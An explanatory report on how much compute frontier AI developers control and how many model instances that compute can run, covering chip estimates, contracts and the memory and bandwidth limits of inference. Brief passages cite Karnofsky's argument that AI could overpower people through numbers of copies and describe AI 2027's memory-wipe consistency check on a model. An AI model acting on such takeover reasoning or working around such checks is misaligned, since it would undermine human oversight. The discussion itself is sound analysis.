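# How much computing capacity frontier AI developers control, and what running hundreds of thousands of AI instances in parallel would mean

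## What it means to run many copies of one AI model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it powers products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run the model in many separate sessions at once without training it again. One session might answer a question about tax while another repairs a piece of software. The supply of specialised chips is the main limit on how many sessions a developer can run. The few companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need these chips both to train the models and to run them. Computing capacity is usually called compute, and it can be measured in chips, arithmetic operations per second or electrical power.

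Some researchers and executives expect that a single company will soon be able to run more AI workers than the number of people it could ever hire. Whether they are right depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse, partly because the word "copy" is ambiguous.

### What a chip does when a model runs

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with fixed instructions for multiplying them with an input. Software first splits a text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and turns each token into numbers. The chip multiplies these numbers with the weights, layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the chip starts again. Each new token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model that uses a trillion parameters needs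 about two trillion operations per token.

Loading data from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Compute Forecast*, by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, explains that the chip must load the model's weights from memory into its processors for every token it generates. It also loads the context cache, which holds the stored results of everything the session has read and written so far. The cache spares the chip from recomputing all that text each time, but it grows as the text grows.

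Training uses the same multiplications to adjust the model's weights. The chip predicts the next token in an existing text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes each weight slightly. Because of this backward pass, each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in ordinary use, and training covers trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds, which also changes the weights. Inference, which means running the finished model, doesn't change them.

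Many sessions can share the same weights because each session only reads them. Each session has its own context, which consists of the instructions it received, the documents it has opened and the text it has produced. A running session with its own context and task is an instance. An agent is an instance that works on a task over many steps and can use tools, such as a program that executes code. Several agents that work on one job and can exchange results make up a multi-agent run, which newspapers call a swarm.

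The *Compute Forecast* describes an imagined 2027 inference chip running a very large model. The model's weights take up 5 terabytes of the chip's memory, leaving 11 terabytes for context. Under the forecast's assumptions, that is enough for 440 instances at 25 gigabytes each. The instances have separate contexts but share one copy of the weights, which the chip can load once per step and apply to the whole group, called a batch.

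Authors do not agree on the vocabulary, which matters when comparing their numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, writes that each instance of a frontier model needs a few dozen chips, where an instance is the loaded model with all the sessions it may be serving. The *Compute Forecast* also calls the loaded model an instance and calls the sessions "parallel copies". A reader who thinks Epoch AI's instance is a single session could underestimate the number of sessions by a factor of hundreds.

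Two instances of one model have the same knowledge from training and the same defects. Neither can see the other's context unless software passes text between them. Their outputs can differ even from identical starting points, because the choice of each token involves chance. A developer can also save a context, erase it or start again from an earlier point. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a safety check that relies on this. A supervisor gives a model the same problem twice, wiping its memory and changing the framing in between, and treats a difference between the answers as suspicious.

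### Train once, deploy many

A developer pays to train a model once, and each further instance costs only its inference, whereas training twice as many doctors takes twice as many years of medical school. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. Because all the instances share the benefit, a company can sensibly spend far more on training one model than anyone could spend on educating one person. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner extends the point to learning on the job. He argues that a firm with a hundred million new human recruits would have to introduce each of them to its work, but could teach one AI researcher and then copy it.

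Epoch AI draws a stronger conclusion: AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the number of chips more than doubles the output. Let *T* be the compute used to train a model, *I* the compute used to run it, and *f(T, I)* the output. The argument needs two assumptions.

1. For a given model, output rises in proportion to inference compute, so that *f(T, I) = g(T) · I*. Twice the copies do twice the work.
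2. Developers can trade training against inference at a steady rate: *f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)* for some positive constant *c*. With a tenth of the training compute, a developer needs *10^c* times the inference compute for the same output.

Practical techniques support the second assumption. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, so that each later answer takes less compute. Or it can use less compute for training and more for each answer, by having the model write out its reasoning or make many attempts and keep the best one.

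Setting *x = T* in the second assumption gives *f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c)*, which by the first assumption equals *g(1) · I · T^c*. Output is therefore proportional to *I · T^c*. A developer that doubles its chips can double both *T* and *I*, which multiplies output by *2^(1+c)*. Epoch AI estimates that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling the chips quadruples output, because the developer can run twice as many copies and each copy gets twice as much output from its compute.

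In practice, training can be traded against inference only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that the result still holds if the trade works only while the ratio of *T* to *I* stays within fixed bounds, which is roughly the position of a developer that expands both together. Even then, the increasing returns must eventually stop, because no computer can produce an original token with less than about one operation, and for any given task there is presumably an amount of training beyond which more brings no useful improvement. Returns therefore increase only for some number of doublings, but the effect within that range could be large. In Epoch AI's toy economy, where AI systems manufacture chips and all the output goes into making more of them, each doubling of the chip stock multiplies the stock's growth rate by *2^c*, so growth accelerates.

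The first assumption looks like the weaker of the two. Twice as many instances can handle twice as many customer-service calls, because the calls are independent. The assumption fits a research project badly, because some steps have to wait for others and two instances may work on the same idea. Epoch AI itself lists linear scaling among the unrealistic features of its toy economy, and it sets aside the fall in prices that a large increase in AI output might cause. Each additional instance also takes up memory and processor time that other instances or the training of the next model could use.

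### Four counts that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer's chips can run 1,000 instances at once and the developer keeps the chips busy around the clock. The 1,000 is the number of *instances running at one moment*, the only one of the four counts that the chips limit directly.

The number of sessions per day also depends on how long each session lasts. A developer running 1,000 instances at once can get through 288,000 five-minute sessions in a day, or 4,000 six-hour programming jobs. The number of sessions running at any moment equals the number started per hour multiplied by their average length in hours, so a product with a million five-minute sessions a day may need only about 3,500 instances at a time on average, and more at busy hours.

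*Hours worked* come to 24,000 a day in both cases, or 3,000 eight-hour shifts. Real figures are lower because agents often wait for a test to finish or a person to reply. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift, and the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, according to company figures relayed by the investor Tomasz Tunguz. These figures measure working time and the number of instances, not how many additional researchers would produce the same output. Tunguz asks whether a threefold gain might only reflect a machine working 24 hours a day while a person works eight.

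Estimating the number of *human workers matched*, or worker-equivalents, requires an exchange rate between machine work and human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides the tokens that a company's models process in a day by the tokens that a person effectively processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. It limits the result to tasks that current AI can do. OpenAI has instead measured work in human time. According to its *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request that the company estimated would take a person more than half an hour. The token method assumes that a machine's token is worth as much as a person's. The time method depends on the accuracy of the estimate and on the agent having done the job properly.

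The number of human hours that one instance-hour replaces can matter more than any other factor, and it is zero for a task the model cannot do. If the thousand instances work at ten times human speed and never fail, their 24,000 hours a day replace 240,000 human hours, or the eight-hour shifts of 30,000 people. If half of what they produce is useless, the number falls to 15,000 people, and the time people spend identifying the useless half reduces it further.

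### Where "hundreds of thousands of copies" comes from

The idea that an AI workforce could be enormous from its first day is older than the current agents. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI would not need to be cleverer than people to overpower them. The compute used to train the first human-level system, he wrote, could afterwards run several hundred million copies "for about a year each". His footnote divides an assumed 10^30 operations for training by an assumed 10^14 operations per second for running one copy, which gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of total running time. The number of simultaneous copies depends on the period over which the developer spreads that compute. Over one year it would run 300 million copies, while a cluster that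 had finished the training in three months could run over a billion copies for three months.

Aschenbrenner wrote of many millions of copies, "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents". He reached the larger figure by dividing the number of tokens that a 2027 fleet of chips might generate by the number that represents one person's thinking, so it estimates how many human workers the chips could match, not how many sessions would run. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it", working separately or together, and called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He gave no calculation, only a reference to the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

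Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and asked readers to think about national security by imagining 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He did not derive the 50 million from a number of instances. Fortune (2026) reported the image as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates.

The AI Futures Project's research page summarises one prediction of *AI 2027* as the internal deployment of "hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants" by 2027. In the scenario, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published on 3 April 2025, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of its model in parallel, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This is the most careful of the four statements because it gives separate figures for copies and equivalent human workers, but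 it is still a scenario. According to a November 2025 note, 2027 was the single most likely year for such AI in the group's forecasts, while their median dates were somewhat later.

### From chips to oversight

Several steps lie between a stock of chips and its effects. The chips, which analysts often express as a number of Nvidia's H100 model, determine how many instances can run and how fast. Speed, reliability and the type of task determine how many worker-equivalents those instances make. Somebody then has to organise them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that usable research effort equals whichever is scarcer: the raw effort, or the means to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Even well-organised effort produces research output only as far as the other inputs allow, and Amodei compares adding effort without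 them to an air force hiring more pilots when it has run out of planes. As the instances do more of the work, people can check a smaller share of it themselves.

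## How much computing capacity the leading developers control

Developers rarely publish how many chips they have, so outsiders estimate the number from electricity, spending and construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives such estimates for the five developers that probably had the most compute at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are laboratories inside larger companies. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

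| Developer | Median, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | What the estimate mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's disclosure of its electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip stock and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A competitor's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
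| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about two data centres |

Epoch AI (2026) calculates a chip's H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit excludes memory, so it misstates how many instances a chip can serve.

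Epoch AI calculates the intervals by simulation. It gives every uncertain input a range, draws many combinations of values at random and reports the interval that holds the middle 90% of the results. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute, but Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide at the time, which would give the five developers 38%. The worldwide figure is uncertain because it assumes that chips start operating three months after they are sold. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half. Other companies used the remaining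 chips for purposes such as recommending videos, generating images and running freely downloadable models.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses. This grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Converting power into computing capacity requires knowing which chips were installed, since newer ones do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year resembles the mix Nvidia was selling that year, after a delay for installation. OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips until the end of 2025, and it rents them for several years at a time, so older ones stay in use.

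An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2.09 kilowatts but counts as 2.53 H100e, or 0.83 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI's mix for late 2025 has roughly 148 chips of the H100's generation for every 100 Blackwells. Together, these 248 chips count as 401 H100e and draw about 424 kilowatts, or 1.06 kilowatts per H100e. Some even older chips raise the average to about 1.1. Dividing 1.9 million kilowatts by 1.1 gives a little over 1.7 million H100e.

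OpenAI did not say what its 1.9 GW includes. Epoch AI thinks it is 90% likely to mean the computing equipment alone. If it also includes cooling and the building's other electrical loads, it would support fewer chips, perhaps just over a million H100e. A longer installation delay would also lower the estimate, because fewer of the efficient Blackwells would have been running by December.

OpenAI's spending provides an independent check on the power-based estimate. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates how fast it was spending at the end of the year and divides by the rental price of a chip-hour to get 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions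 to get from a yearly total to a single date.

Anthropic has made no such disclosure, and the main evidence comes from its chief competitor. Epoch AI starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. About half of that power probably fed Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less arithmetic per watt than the average of Anthropic's other chips. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates the whole fleet at 1.19 million H100e. Reported spending doesn't fit the memo well. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain part of the gap. Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, offers some independent support for the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the campus alone held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Anthropic was renting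 many more chips elsewhere.

### Why the ranges for Google and Meta are so wide

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were probably installed and running. Google DeepMind's share of this is hard to determine. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to other businesses. But some of that half runs Gemini, DeepMind's model, for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took up 35% of the Cloud half (range 20% to 61%) and 57% of the other half (range 40% to 81%). By the central guesses, DeepMind used 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

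Other evidence does little to narrow this down. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, attributed about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training and research alone. If that is right, and half of Google's compute goes to Google Cloud, only about 10% is left for DeepMind's consumer products and Google's other internal uses, which is hardly enough.

Meta has a similar problem with recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. They support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them many chips. But it has also hired aggressively for its frontier laboratory and promised its researchers more compute per person than any competitor. Epoch AI puts the laboratory's share of about 1.7 million running H100e at 33% to 81%, a range it calls "pretty rough", and adds a small amount for chips that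 Meta rented.

SpaceXAI's interval is narrower because nearly all of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, for which SpaceX has published chip counts. The median estimate is 635,000 H100e in Epoch AI's documentation and 615,000 on the launch page. The difference depends on how much of a new part of Colossus 2 was switched on by the end of December.

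### Using chips and owning them

These estimates count the chips a developer can use, whoever owns them. A ranking by ownership looks quite different, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and just over 5% to all Chinese companies together. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI calculates that the five American companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025.

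For many purposes this makes no difference, since a company that has reserved chips decides what runs on them. But customers can also reach Claude and OpenAI's models through cloud companies, and the developer may be unable to switch the chips that serve those customers to research. This kind of inference took about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and Epoch AI includes it because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch AI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI did not pay for. Those chips may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, so more instances of OpenAI's models could be running than its own fleet would allow.

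A developer's contracts determine how long it keeps its capacity. Anthropic described its contracts in October 2026 in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the chips. It can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

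Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI is looser. Anthropic may pay up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia chips into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once everything has been delivered, which the companies expect in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, close to the rate at which Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI, a competitor, could then withdraw a large part of Anthropic's capacity within three months, but the large amount of revenue it would lose probably protects Anthropic better than the wording of the contract does.

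Anthropic is also arranging dedicated capacity, though mostly without owning it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement for more than 1 GW of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Other companies own the data centres for these chips and lease them to an intermediary called Fluidstack. Google, which competes with Anthropic through DeepMind, has agreed to cover part of the data centres' lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay.

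### Customers, experiments and final training runs

A developer divides its chips between serving customers and doing research and development (R&D). Part of the R&D compute goes to the final training run, which produces the model that goes on sale. The rest is experiment compute, which researchers use to try out ideas, usually on smaller models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and R&D, or very roughly 900,000 H100e each at the end of the year. R&D had taken a larger share in 2024, and Epoch AI found that most of that year's R&D compute went to experiments.

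A final training run can use a small share of a company's chips. Meta used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had the equivalent of about 248,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though the true figure could be half or twice that. Experiments use so much of the rest that some researchers expect them, rather than the supply of AI workers, to limit the speed of AI research.

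Anthropic's accounts show an even larger share going to R&D. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude took at most another 7%, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. These are shares of spending, and the shares of chips may differ somewhat.

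"Internal use" includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. When an agent writes code for an Anthropic researcher, the chip is doing inference, but the cost is not counted under serving customers. The 27% is therefore not the full share of Anthropic's chips that run instances, because it leaves out the instances most relevant to AI research.

Developers can move chips between these uses fairly freely. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If OpenAI had stopped all R&D in December 2025 and used all its compute to serve customers, it could have roughly doubled its inference capacity. Judging by its spending, Anthropic could have increased its inference capacity to as much as 3.8 times its actual level by doing the same in the first half of 2026. A company could do this briefly, for example while demand is unusually high, but it would give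 up work on its next model.

Moving chips from serving customers to research reduces revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers it spent $2.4 billion to serve, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent. Moving a tenth of that serving capacity to research would have put about $1.6 billion of revenue at risk over those six months and increased its R&D compute by only 4%. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, because a company can turn away its least valuable customers first or cut free access. Still, a developer with more demand than it can serve will probably be reluctant to take chips from paying customers for research.

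Developers also can't use all their chips interchangeably. Anthropic's fleet contains Trainium chips, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and software tuned for one kind must be adapted to run well on another. A large training run also needs thousands of closely connected chips at the same time, while inference can use smaller groups in many places.

### From December 2025 to late 2026

The December 2025 estimates are badly out of date by the end of 2026. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and because its chips also became more efficient, its H100e count rose about seventeenfold in two years, from 103,000 to 1.74 million. Epoch AI's documentation gives a mid-2026 figure for only one of the five developers, SpaceXAI, which had about 1.1 million H100e available after subtracting the capacity SpaceX was renting to Anthropic. SpaceX was also due to rent 110,000 chips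 to Google from October 2026.

Some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. That would give OpenAI 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e if all the chips it adds need about 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, as the GB200 does. In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 amount. Since each dollar buys more computing power every year, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, which would put it above 5 million H100e.

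Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has been growing threefold.

The sum is hard to convert into a number of chips because Anthropic was paying such different prices for compute. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and in 2026 demand exceeded what it had booked. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended S-1, in which Anthropic attributes its loss for the quarter primarily to $2 billion of charges for a donation programme and $5 billion of short-term compute. The company says this short-term compute "costs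 significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year contracts.

Rental prices can differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour on long contracts signed in 2025. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, which comes to about $4.50 per H100e-hour. For one quarter, $10 billion would rent 3 million H100e at $1.50 an hour or 1 million at $4.50. If Anthropic spent half of that at each price, it had about 2 million. This calculation is rough, and neither price is Anthropic's own, but it suggests that the forecast of 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year was too high for Anthropic, unless an exceptional amount of capacity arrived in the fourth quarter.

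Much more capacity is on order. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Hindustan Times reports that about $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, and some payments run until 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many chips the company will have in any one year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that much of the money is for Anthropic Direct, the company's dedicated infrastructure, which it hopes will replace the expensive short-term compute.

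### Memory, power and money

All year, developers wanted more compute than they could get. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a conference in June 2026 that there would not be enough compute in the world to satisfy demand. He estimated that only 10 to 20 million people used agents, compared with about a billion who used ChatGPT. His claim is weak evidence on its own because he was defending his company's enormous spending, but chip rental prices had also risen by about 30% during the year by May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an analysis that found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. In April, Anthropic stopped letting customers use their ordinary Claude subscriptions for outside tools such as the agent OpenClaw. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote that they would have to buy extra capacity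 instead.

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has doubled every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling about 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of the nearly $700 billion the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 pays for leases and power contracts that will provide compute only later.

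High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data, is the most expensive part of an AI chip. It made up 63% of component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This rise alone does not show that memory is holding back production, because it could result from scarcity or from chips carrying more memory. Either way, chip makers cannot expand their output much unless the supply of this memory grows too.

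A finished chip still needs a building with electricity. A large grid connection and the necessary permits take a long time to obtain, so companies cannot build on just any empty land. Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers that already had suitable sites, so that construction could proceed at five places at once. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Better rules might shorten the wait, but power stations and transmission lines would still take time to build.

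Money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle, at least for the leading companies. A 1 GW data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI identified almost $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's project, announced when Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year. But most of these loans depended on Broadcom or Google agreeing to bear part of any losses. Investors who lent without Broadcom's support, and who would be repaid after the other lenders, asked for 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. The big cloud companies have less spare cash than they did, since in June Epoch AI expected their investment to overtake the cash from their operations during the third quarter.

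OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their computing capacity faster than the world's total has grown, by taking a larger share of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the two started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their capacity could grow only about as fast as the industry produces chips. For them to keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

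## How one chip serves many instances at once

How many instances a stock of chips can run often depends more on how much data the chips can hold and how fast they can read it than on how fast they calculate. Frontier models are too big for one chip, so a group of chips splits up the weights and works almost like one large chip. A common group is Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips joined by fast links.

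Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how such a rack would run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot has released the weights, so outsiders know the model's structure. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' structure secret, and their instances may need more or less memory than Kimi's.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

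An instance starts with prefill, in which the chips process all the prompt's tokens together and store the results in the context cache. Then, during decode, the chips write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it.

Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. A rack of 72 GB300s, a version of the GB200 with more memory, can do almost 1,900 operations on 4-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations per token, so reading a byte of weights for a single token gives the processors only four operations to do. This hardly matters in prefill, because the chips use each weight for thousands of tokens once they have read it. In decode, a lone instance would leave the processors idle more than 99% of the time, waiting for memory.

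Batching reduces the waste, because the whole batch shares one reading of the weights and only the caches are separate. Epoch AI works out the saving for requests with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens on a rack of GB200s. Reading the weights a thousand times, once for each token of the answer, takes at least 868 milliseconds, however many requests share the reading. Each request adds about half a millisecond for its own cache. A batch of 200 takes at least 968 milliseconds and a batch of 400 at least 1,068, so producing twice as many answers takes only 10% longer.

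Prefill takes about one millisecond of arithmetic per request, and batching doesn't reduce that. But prefill mainly uses the processors while decode mainly uses the memory, so the software can cut a new prompt into chunks and process them while other instances are writing. Epoch AI calculates that, with this technique, the rack's total output rises until about 870 requests share it. Beyond that, the processors are fully busy, and a larger batch only makes each request take longer. With 25,000-token prompts, the processors are fully busy at about 130 requests.

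### How many instances fit, and how fast they run

Two limits on decode follow. Let *M* be the memory of the group of chips, *W* the size of the weights, *C* the context cache of one instance, *B* the memory bandwidth (how much data the chips can read per second) and *N* the number of instances.

1. The weights and all the caches must fit into memory, so *N* ≤ (*M* − *W*) / *C*.
2. For each new token, the chips must read the weights and all the caches, so the time per token is at least (*W* + *N* · *C*) / *B*.

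The GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory and can read 576 terabytes per second. Kimi's weights take up 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits each. If each instance needs 5 gigabytes of cache, which for Kimi would be a context of roughly 140,000 tokens, the remaining 20.2 terabytes can hold about 4,000 instances. Reading everything once takes 36 milliseconds and produces one token for each instance, so each instance writes about 28 tokens a second.

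The table shows what happens with smaller batches. The last column corrects for the losses on real hardware.

| Instances | Data read per step (TB) | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20.5 | 28 | 112,000 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 10.5 | 55 | 110,000 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 105 | 105,000 | 27 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 230 | 92,000 | 51 |
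| 100 | 1.0 | 576 | 58,000 | 93 |

Without the correction, half as many instances run almost exactly twice as fast, and the rack's total output hardly changes. The tradeoff gets worse as the batch shrinks. Going from 400 instances to 100 makes each one two and a half times as fast, but the rack loses more than a third of its output because fewer instances share each reading of the weights. A count of instances therefore means little without their speed, since the same rack could run 4,000 slow instances or 400 fast ones.

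More memory lets a rack serve more instances only if those instances can run slowly. When the memory is full, the time per token is *M* / *B*, whatever the model. The GB200 rack has the same bandwidth as the GB300 rack but only 13.4 terabytes of memory, so it runs each instance at 43 tokens a second when its memory is full. At that speed or above, the two racks can serve the same number of instances, so the GB300's extra 7 terabytes help only at lower speeds.

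Real chips don't reach their rated speeds. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic structure as K2.6. The calculations fit best when they assumed 65% of the rated arithmetic speed, 30% of the rated bandwidth and an extra 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure looks low partly because it includes the time the chips spend passing data to each other. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as roughly the minimum speed for a service that feels acceptable. The rack could run about 3,200 of the example's instances at that speed according to the two formulas alone, but only about 700 after the correction. A well-tuned rack may do better, since the runs with the highest output used far fewer than 72 chips and came closer to the theory than the others.

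A developer can't buy unlimited speed either. Epoch AI found in an earlier paper that, for a model that uses all its parameters for every token, the achievable speed grows with the cube root of the chips' memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth gives only twice the speed. Spreading the model over more chips lets them read the weights faster, but they then have to exchange results more often, and network delay limits the speed.

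Measurements published in November 2026 show the same trade-off between speed and total output on Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a Vera Rubin rack handling 1,536 requests at once generated 31.9 tokens a second for each, or about 49,000 in total. One request in ten waited more than 9 seconds for its first token. With five requests, a system of the same type generated 160.9 tokens a second for each, or 804 in total, and nine in ten got their first token within 0.2 seconds. Each request ran about five times as fast, but total output was more than 98% lower. This comparison probably overstates the loss of output, since the system might have been able to serve more than five requests at 160 tokens a second.

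### What changes the limits

Most large models now use a *mixture of experts*, which divides their weights into many separate blocks, the experts, and passes each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, Moonshot's larger model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. For each token, it uses 16 of its 896 experts, or an estimated 50 billion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the memory must still hold every expert, since the next token may need any of them. The chips also read less of the weights, but only when batches are small. Once about a hundred instances share a batch of Kimi K2.6, their tokens together need practically all the experts, and the chips have to read the full weights.

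Lower precision saves memory and reading time but may make the answers worse. The weights in the worked example would take up a terabyte if stored at 8 bits instead of 4, but the rack would hold only 100 fewer than its 4,000 instances. Shrinking the cache matters far more. If each instance's cache took 2.5 gigabytes, the rack would hold about 8,000 instances, still at 28 tokens a second. Model designers therefore put much work into the cache. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version, which requires the chips to do about three times as much of the arithmetic that relates each new token to the earlier ones.

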